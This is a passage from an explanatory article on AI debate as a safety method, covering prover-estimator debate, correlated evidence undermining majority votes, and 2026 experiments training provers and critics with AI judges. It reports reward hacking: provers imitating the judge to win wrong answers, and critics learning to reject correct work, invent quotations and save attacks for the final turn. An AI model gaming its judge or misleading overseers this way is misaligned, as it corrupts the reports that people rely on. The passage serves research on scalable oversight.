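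The construction also needs a great deal of evidence, because it involves a vote at every level of the argument and each vote needs fresh evidence. With five copies per vote and five levels, each basic claim would need 5⁵ = 3,125 independent pieces of evidence. A large scientific literature might come close for a few questions, but nobody has that many independent reasons to think that one function in the bank's software is correct.

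The revised paper uses the ρ condition and leaves the voting theorem out of its main results. Voting wouldn't rescue the bank's argument under the new condition. A doubter can claim that six of the eleven pieces of evidence in one unknown part are wrong. Each piece then has only a 6/1,100 chance of being wrong, about 0.5 percent, but the conclusion again gets a probability of 0. Voting raises ρ from 100 to 183.

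The 2025 version made this sort of doubt riskier by letting the estimator's probability for each subclaim depend on the answers to earlier ones. A doubter who said that independent subclaims would fail together had to predict that, if one was wrong, the next would be too, and the prover could challenge that prediction.

In the revised paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest a different way to rescue some fragile arguments. The prover could supply machine-checked proofs in Lean for the mathematical subclaims, and the debate could cover the rest. A proof with a thousand steps that must all be right is fragile in a debate, but Lean can check every step. At the bank, Lean could confirm that a transfer never creates or destroys money, while the debaters argue about whether the change does what the bank wanted. This works only if someone can state the fragile part of the argument formally.

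### When the evidence shares a mistake

Voting can also lead the designer to accept a false claim. Without voting, a fragile argument can get a true claim rejected but can't get a false one accepted. With voting, the debate determines what most of the evidence supports, and the designer takes that as the answer to the original question. If the pieces of evidence share a mistake, an honest prover can correctly report a misleading majority and get a false claim accepted. Voting is therefore safe only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

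If five independent pieces of evidence are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.9 percent of the time. If the five always fail together, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and adding more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. For example, five AI reviewers might all misunderstand how a software library handles time zones.

The protocol has no way to check whether pieces of evidence are independent. The judge can examine one piece and find it sound, but this doesn't show whether it would have failed if the others had. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence could accurately say if they are independent, but leave the question open.

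A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, tries to measure the danger. Its author imagines a "blind spot" that occasionally makes every piece of evidence wrong at once. Each piece has the same error rate as before, so checking pieces one at a time reveals nothing unusual. The post then asks how often a majority could be wrong if the judge knows only the error rate of each piece, e, and the correlation between the errors of any two pieces, c. It applies Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, which for a large number of interchangeable pieces gives a ceiling of

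c × e(1 − e) / (c × e(1 − e) + (½ − e)²).

If e is 0.1 and c is 0.01, the ceiling is about 0.56 percent, however many pieces there are. According to the post, a correlation this small limits even ten billion pieces to the value of 100 independent ones. That comparison understates the risk, because 100 independent pieces with this error rate would produce a wrong majority less than once in a billion billion votes.

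The post is also wrong to call the shared blind spot the worst case. Three wrong pieces out of five are enough to swing the vote, so a blind spot that makes all five wrong produces two more errors than necessary. Suppose instead that one time in six, a random three of the five pieces are wrong, and the rest of the time all five are right. Each piece is wrong 10 percent of the time (1/6 × 3/5), but the majority is wrong 16.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if the pieces were always wrong together. The correlation between pieces is about 0.44, so partly correlated evidence can make the majority wrong more often than perfectly correlated evidence does.

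If the reviewer assumes independence, the vote seems to be right 99.1 percent of the time, which is above the 90 percent threshold, so the bank would accept. If the vote is really right 83.3 percent of the time, the expected loss is 1.5 from accepting and 0.83 from rejecting, so the bank should reject.

An auditor could still detect the problem by checking pieces in pairs. Among 1,000 pairs from past debates, both pieces should be wrong about 10 times if the errors are independent, about 50 times in the three-out-of-five case, and about 100 times if the pieces always fail together. The post similarly proposes that auditors estimate the correlation from past debates and that the protocol refuse to trust a vote if the ceiling is too high. The post notes that this requires a history of debates, and that a patient adversary could build up a clean record before attacking. The audit also misses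 any mistake that the auditors themselves share.

The post formalises a problem that the protocol's designers had already raised, and the author accepts that their theorem is correct under its assumptions. The author doesn't work on debate protocols, and nobody who does had checked the analysis. Despite the error about the worst case, the main point holds, because one shared blind spot is enough to remove the benefit of extra votes.

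If the evidence comes from language models, shared mistakes are likely. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If 15 models made mistakes independently and were each right 80 percent of the time, their majority would be correct on 99.6 percent of yes-or-no questions.

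Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more accurate models tend to be more alike. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently make some of the same mistakes on difficult science questions, but it compared them on only 46 questions, and one comparison was not statistically significant.

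A designer would probably get more from different kinds of evidence than from more AI opinions. A test that runs the bank's code can be wrong too, but it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as a model that reads the code.

### Barnes's objection

In June 2025, Beth Barnes, who had worked on the 2019 debate experiments, commented on prover-estimator debate under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading.

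One of Barnes's two broad reasons for hope was that obfuscated arguments might rarely matter, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for anything they know. She thought exceptions to the second explanation were easy to find, and mentioned unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without translated examples. Such a model may know what a sentence means without having an argument that a person could follow. But she allowed that exceptions might be rare, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

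Her other hope was for a protocol that could tell whether the debaters could have found a flaw if there was one, as they could in the proof behind the primality test. Such a protocol could accept some large and fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject. Li and colleagues' lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the critic can locate the flaw only by asking for human judgements.

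Irving agreed with Barnes's comment and said the team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, since most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted those experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which is much weaker evidence about whether anyone should rely on it.

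Jacob Pfau objected that Barnes might already have known that obfuscated arguments need only threaten completeness, but that the result would still be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The challenge in her original post was to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved its examples.

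How large an advance the protocol is therefore depends on the comparison. In theory, it improves on the older recursive debates, which a debater could win with an obfuscated argument. Compared with a judge who rejects everything suspicious, however, its advantage is limited to true claims with stable arguments, and nobody knows how many important claims have such arguments.

Thomas Kwa, another reader, asked which claims might lack an argument that meets the 2025 definition. Barnes answered that the definition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The ρ version accepts such an argument if the designer chooses a large enough ρ, but raising ρ shrinks the reward for honesty. Irving explained that the prover must also know the answers to its subclaims, because otherwise a mathematical trick could supply any amount of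 apparently independent evidence in a form that no debater could evaluate.

Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and the judge, who can't see it, must decide whether it uses theorem Y. The dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't show which proof is the textbook's. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, much as a researcher does when giving advice. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

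### When a designer can afford to lose true claims

A false acceptance costs the bank nine times as much as a false rejection. Suppose an AI submits 100 safe changes and 10 faulty ones. A default-reject rule that stops all the faulty changes but also rejects 40 safe ones costs the bank 40 false rejections. Accepting everything costs the equivalent of 90, so the default-reject rule is better.

This calculation treats every safe change as equally valuable. The rejected ones are probably the large, interconnected changes that people most wanted an AI for, because those have the longest chains of parts that must all work. If each rejected change was worth three times as much as an average one, the bank would lose 120 by using the rule and would do better accepting everything. The loss is easier to bear if the bank can keep using its old software or send the most valuable rejected changes to a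 specialist.

Even if the bank can afford the lost claims, it still needs a reason to trust the accepted ones. In 2025, Marie Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketched what such a case would involve in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and would have to establish four things:

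- the agent has become good at the debate game;
- being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest;
- the agent won't become much less honest while in use;
- the setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems about prover-estimator debate support only part of the second point. They connect honesty to doing well in the game, assuming that the honest arguments are stable and the final judgements are correct. If an agent's true research findings mostly rest on fragile arguments, honest answers won't score well. Training and testing must establish that the agent plays well, and the training has to explore enough strategies that the agent doesn't settle on a poor one. For the third point, the sketch relies on continued training during use.

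The last requirement suits some work much better than other work. A company can tolerate a research agent that occasionally recommends a useless experiment, as long as no single result can do serious harm. The bank's payment software is a harder case, because an agent that is honest about 99 percent of its changes could still introduce a single vulnerability that lets someone empty an account.

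## Training with a critic without drifting into blanket rejection

The safety case assumes that training by debate makes an agent good at debating honestly, and most of the evidence on whether it does dates from 2026. In these experiments, a prover writes an answer, a critic argues against it, and a weaker judge accepts or rejects it. The prover gets more reward when the judge accepts the answer, and the critic gets more when the judge rejects it. After training, the developer uses only the prover's answers.

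This design rewards the critic for every rejection, deserved or not. If the bank's AI submits a safe change, a critic that says it is safe gets almost no reward, while a critic that invents a plausible security hole may get some. A critic that gets good enough at inventing holes will lead the judge to reject everything, which makes the judge useless for training.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

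Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried the design at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdict is the reward. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both prover and critic, with different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67 percent of the problems. The prover started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

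The judge voted eight times on each answer. The prover's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share, so if the prover won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. In this setup, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one prover with the judge but no critic, and another with rewards based on the true answers.

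| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45 percent of the performance gap. The critic added 2.1 points, and the true answers added 4.7, so the share is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45.

The 45 percent is less certain than the two points behind it, because the true-answer figure comes from a single run. If that figure were 75.9 percent, the lower end of its 95 percent interval, the same two points would be a recovery of about 66 percent.

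Without a critic, the prover learned to fool the judge, and after the peak its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. By 30 percent of the way through training, it was imitating the judge or an approving critic in about 90 percent of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one of these solutions, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The prover answered 128, wrote that the critic couldn't find any flaws, and added "Easy win." The judge accepted the answer, but the correct count is 704. The prover had assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, but she may have typed it already or may type it after some of the others.

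With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. This matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. Training took longer with the critic, because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter and use half of each batch to train the critic.

### The critic fools the judge too

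These results depend on a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without one, the objections grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the prover's accuracy then collapsed, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every extra word, prevented this. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

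A critic can expose a flaw in a hundred words. In one debate, the prover had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers that were the roots of a cubic equation. It relied on a condition that every such equation meets, but that doesn't guarantee three real roots. The critic pointed out that the equation had only one real root at the prover's chosen value, and the judge ruled against the prover. At the bank, a critic could use a hundred words to name a line of code and an input that breaks it. It would struggle to explain a flaw that arises only when five functions interact, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may keep out such objections.

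The limit didn't make the critic honest. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way with a prompt that told it always to argue against the solution. Some of its objections correctly identified steps that the prover had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but even one vote gave the critic a reward of 0.125, while conceding gave it nothing.

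Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. They keep only the prover's answers, so they don't mind if the critic lies as long as those answers improve. They see the critic's advantage as partly intended, because it forces the prover to be overwhelmingly convincing. But they were less happy that the critic in the debates wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

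Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws. In preliminary runs, this worked no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. They give no figures or explanation, so the result is weak evidence about draws in general, though it fits the worry from the 2019 debates that a draw lets a dishonest debater avoid losing.

Making the judge pick the better of two solutions also failed. Provers learned to exploit this forced choice faster than they exploited a judge that saw one solution at a time, because the judge often picked a solution for reasons other than correctness.

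### Better answers, more false rejections

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment, published in July 2026, in which the critic did corrupt the judge. That experiment used MATH, an older set of competition problems, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as both prover and critic and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer version of the debate, the prover gave a solution, the critic objected, the prover replied and the critic had the last word.

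After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it called the solution correct in its first turn and attacked it in its last, when the prover could no longer answer. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model, drifted the same way, but more slowly and mildly.

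Yet the prover's accuracy kept rising. With the weak judge, the prover ended up more accurate than one trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained on the true answers. The main comparison used a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The evidence for this ranking is therefore weak, but the combination of better answers and worse verdicts still needs explaining.

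### How the prover can keep learning

When training compares a prover's attempts at the same problem, it reinforces an attempt that earns a higher reward than the others, even if that reward is low.

Suppose 60 percent of a prover's answers are right, and the prover earns a reward of 1 for each answer the judge accepts. At first, the judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Later, the critic's arguments lead the judge to accept only 30 percent of the right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns 0.30 on average, compared with 0.05 for a wrong one. The average over all answers is 0.20, so right answers earn 0.10 more than average and wrong answers earn 0.15 less.

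The difference between the two acceptance rates is called Youden's J:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

It falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in this example. If training subtracts the average reward of each group of attempts, as the MATH experiment did, J is also the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one.

Many algorithms also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. In *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the advantage is then

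J / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Here q falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and the advantage falls from about 1.09 to 0.63. The prover therefore learns at a little over half its earlier speed, but still in the right direction. In Rad and colleagues' model, the prover improves whenever J is above zero, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is below zero. They trained a small model on Python problems with planted grading errors, and its accuracy rose or fell as the model predicted.

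If the judge rejects everything, J falls to zero and the prover stops learning. In practice, learning almost stops before that point. Suppose the judge accepts 1 percent of right answers and no wrong ones, so J is still positive. With eight attempts per problem and 60 percent of them right, the judge has only about a 5 percent chance of accepting at least one. In the other 95 percent of groups, every attempt gets zero reward and the prover learns nothing. Averaging several votes delays this, because a right answer with two votes out of eight still scores higher than a wrong one with none, even though most votes reject both.

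J is also an average, so it can hide a type of wrong answer that often fools the judge. Suppose one wrong answer in twenty imitates the judge, as the provers without a critic did at Google DeepMind, and the judge accepts 60 percent of these. If it accepts about 2 percent of the other wrong answers, the overall figure is still 5 percent and J is still 0.25. But the imitations receive an average reward of 0.60, twice that of right answers, so training makes them more common. If every wrong answer eventually used this trick, J would be 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, and training would favor wrong answers over right ones.

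A prover can therefore improve under a judge that no company would want to use for real decisions. This doesn't matter if the developer drops the critic and judge after training. If the bank kept them to review finished code, though, they would reject 70 percent of safe changes.

### Critics that are free to agree

A critic that isn't rewarded for rejections behaves differently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did not train the critic and allowed it to agree with the prover. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. They compared debate with a version in which the prover argued for its answer unopposed.

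For three of the five pairs, the critic cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left false rejections roughly unchanged. These figures seem to be shares of all answers, so the reductions would be larger as shares of wrong answers. In one pair, Qwen3.5-122B wrote programs and Qwen3.5-35B judged them. The critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate from 86.4 to 79.0 percent and raised its accuracy by 7.6 points, which is possible only if nearly all the lost acceptances were of wrong programs. Since 26.3 percent of the programs were wrong, the judge stopped accepting more than a quarter of the wrong ones.

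The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, the smaller gpt-oss model verified the answer itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an updated account by the same researchers, reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of the drop may be due to harder problems, since a critic tends to be wrong about the hardest ones. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. If so, false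 rejections stayed flat because these critics seldom objected to correct answers, and training that rewards objections to correct answers would remove that protection.

A reader of the update worried that its main measure, macro-F1, favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split. The F1 score for a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are correct and R is the share of answers in that class that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "right" and "wrong". Suppose half of all answers are right and two judges guess at random. One that accepts half the answers gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90 percent gets about 0.40. An unopposed prover makes the judge accept more often, so the measure could have biased the comparison in debate's favour.

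Elasky and colleagues agreed that this could happen, but it doesn't overturn their result. They calculated that, for the large Qwen pair on programming, random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would have scored 0.487 without a critic and 0.498 with one. The real judges scored 0.692 without a critic and 0.833 with one. By then they had also added maths problems, and Youden's J, which is zero for any random judge, improved significantly in all five combinations of models and tasks where they had reported a benefit.

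### Does the critic need training?

If an ordinary prompted critic already helps, a developer might not need to train one, and could avoid teaching it to fool the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. It then imitated training by selecting the samples that did best with the judge. Applying this selection only to the prover's solutions sometimes lowered accuracy, because the selected solutions were the ones that fooled the judge.

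Adding an ordinary critic generally raised accuracy. Also picking the strongest critiques made almost no further difference. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiment and doesn't regard the critic result as conclusive. Picking the best of a few dozen samples also can't reveal a trick the critic would learn only after thousands of training steps.

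One of its examples shows that a judge can reach the right verdict by relying on a critique with a wrong calculation. A program had to give the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. For a network with a centre and two end points, the program's formula gives 6. The critic's answer was 4, and the judge then gave the program no chance of being correct. The correct answer is 5, because a walk from the centre takes one move to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other.

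Results from real training favour critics that learn. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics from fixed models did no better than no critic. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that critics trained alongside the prover improved factual writing and code more than fixed critics did. A fixed critic may be enough until the prover learns what the critic misses, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that its simulated training may have stopped too early for that to happen.

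Learning can also fail altogether. Guan and Hou trained small Llama models, mostly with 1 billion parameters, in a version of prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. In a sample debate, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 0.5, even though it had access to the passage. The prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

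The estimator's training rewarded noncommittal answers. Guan and Hou trained it to minimise the squared difference between its probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An answer of 0.5 always gives a loss of 0.25. An estimator that is right 60 percent of the time, roughly what they observed, has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 if it answers 0.9 or 0.1, so it does better by answering 0.5. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, but they also had small models, short debates and unreliable final checks. Their experiment shows that good incentives aren't enough when the models can't yet do the task, but it doesn't show what capable models would do.

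### What each error does to training

Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances matter more in training than false rejections, because false acceptances reward the prover for flawed reasoning, while false rejections only withhold a reward. This understates the harm of false rejections when training compares attempts with one another. If the judge accepts one attempt in a group and rejects another that is correct, the correct attempt gets a negative weight, just as a wrong one would.

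The damage from each kind of error also depends on how good the prover already is. On hard problems, false acceptances do more harm. Suppose only 1 percent of answers are right, and the judge accepts half of the right ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. About 91 percent of the answers it rewards are then wrong. On easy problems, false rejections do more harm. If 99 percent of answers are right, and the judge rejects 10 percent of the right ones and 95 percent of the wrong ones, about 91 percent of the answers it rejects are right.

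Rad and colleagues' model gives a similar result for the end of training. If t is the amount of training, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false rejections, but only 1/t with them. Ten times as much training therefore removes 90 percent of the remaining errors, instead of 99 percent, when the judge falsely rejects some answers. A developer could use a strict judge while the prover is mostly wrong and relax it as the prover improves, though nobody seems to have tested such a schedule with a critic.

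Random errors do little harm when they are infrequent enough. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for the whole group of attempts at a problem. With 20 percent of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 point of normal training, although the data don't rule out a loss of almost 3 points. At 40 percent, performance dropped substantially.

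They also tried giving the two errors different rates, but their design couldn't show which error is worse. In each group, they turned every pass into a fail with probability a, and every fail into a pass with probability b. If only one of these happens, all attempts earn the same reward and the group provides no training signal. If both happen, the rewards are reversed. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, 63 percent of groups are unaffected, 34 percent provide no signal and 3 percent have reversed rewards. Swapping a and b gives the same percentages, so the design can't distinguish the effects of the two errors.

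Real judges make errors that a prover can learn to exploit. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter AI judge, the prover's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 achieved with real tests. Both judges accepted over 90 percent of the right answers, but the smaller one's acceptances were less reliable. This fits the view that false acceptances cause the lasting harm, although the two judges differed in other ways and each had only one run.

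Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that the problem is built into training a model on its own verdicts without reference answers, because a model's judgment of an answer it has just read doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is correct. On the other side, Plesner and colleagues cite a study of mathematical verifiers in which reducing false rejections improved training.

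### What to measure

A developer who watches only the reward can't tell a prover that is improving from one that is fooling the judge. With a critic, the win rate can stay steady even while both players get better at deception. The developer should regularly test the current prover, critic and judge on problems with known answers that were kept out of training. The basic measures are the share of right answers the judge rejects and the share of wrong answers it accepts.

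Youden's J is 1 minus the sum of the two. Kenton and colleagues instead track the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. If the judge accepts a right answers and rejects b, and accepts c wrong answers and rejects d, then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

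Each of the four judges in the table sees 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. The first two are the same judge from the earlier example, before and after the critic influenced it.

| Judge | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Verdicts correct | J | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10% | 40% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fooled by the critic | 70% | 5% | 56% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
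| Fooled by the prover | 1% | 85% | 65% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0 | undefined |

The MCC falls by a similar amount whether the critic or the prover has fooled the judge, so a drop reveals a problem but not which of them caused it. The two error rates show which one did. For a given share of right answers, the MCC is also proportional to the advantage in Rad and colleagues' formula, so a falling MCC means a weaker training signal for the prover if training divides by the standard deviation.

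The share of groups in which every attempt receives the same reward is also worth tracking, because it rises as the judge approaches blanket rejection. Someone should also read the wrong answers that receive the highest rewards, to catch a trick before it spreads. The averages would not have revealed the imitations of the judge while they were still rare.

The bank could build its test set from old changes that have run safely for years and others in which it later found holes. With 200 safe changes, a false rejection rate of 10 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so a rise to 20 percent would be easy to see. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge as a stand-in for the truth while training smaller models, though that judge could also have blind spots.

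### Changing what the critic earns

Word limits don't fix the underlying problem, which is that the critic gets more reward for a false objection than for an honest concession. The most direct remedy is to reward the critic for being right. Kenton and colleagues tried this with ground-truth answers and a fixed prover. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so, but one that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy.

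Another option is to check the objection itself. In *RLAC*, the critic names one likely error in the answer, either a wrong fact or an unmet requirement, and an external validator checks it. The critic gains nothing from the objection if the check finds no error. This resembles doubly-efficient debate, where the critic must name one faulty step. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, RLAC improved both factual writing and code, and did better than checking every fact or using a learned reward model. It needs objections that something outside the debate can check. A validator could run the bank's code on an input that supposedly breaks it, but would have more trouble checking a complaint that a change is badly designed.

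Letting the prover reply has produced mixed results. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the prover's solution and falsely claiming that the prover had misread the question. Allowing the prover a rebuttal made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable and the prover nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals did not help the normal judge. In the MATH experiment, the prover could also reply, but the critic then spoke again. That experiment's team has proposed simultaneous final statements, so that neither side can save an attack for the end, but hasn't reported a test.

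Elasky and colleagues propose a reward that doesn't penalize the critic for agreeing with a right answer. If the critic disagrees with the prover, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both get 0 when the answer is right and both lose when it is wrong. Suppose the winner of a disagreement gets 1 and the loser gets −1. When the answer is right, the critic gets 0 by agreeing and 2f − 1 on average by objecting, where f is the chance that the judge wrongly takes its side. Objecting then gives the critic a higher average reward only if f is above one half. Under Kenton and colleagues' reward, the critic gains by objecting whenever that wins even one extra vote. But if a judge already rejects 70 percent of right answers when the critic objects, Elasky and colleagues' reward would still favor objecting. Nobody has yet reported training with it.

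The MATH team has also suggested a large penalty for any objection that the prover can show to be spurious. The size would be hard to choose. Suppose a false objection raises the critic's expected reward by 0.25 and the prover exposes it half the time. The penalty must be more than 0.5 to deter it. But if the judge also mistakes one sound objection in five for a spurious one, even a penalty of 0.5 lowers the expected reward for a sound objection by 0.1. A critic that expects to gain only 0.08, before the penalty, from pointing out a real but subtle flaw would do better not to raise it.
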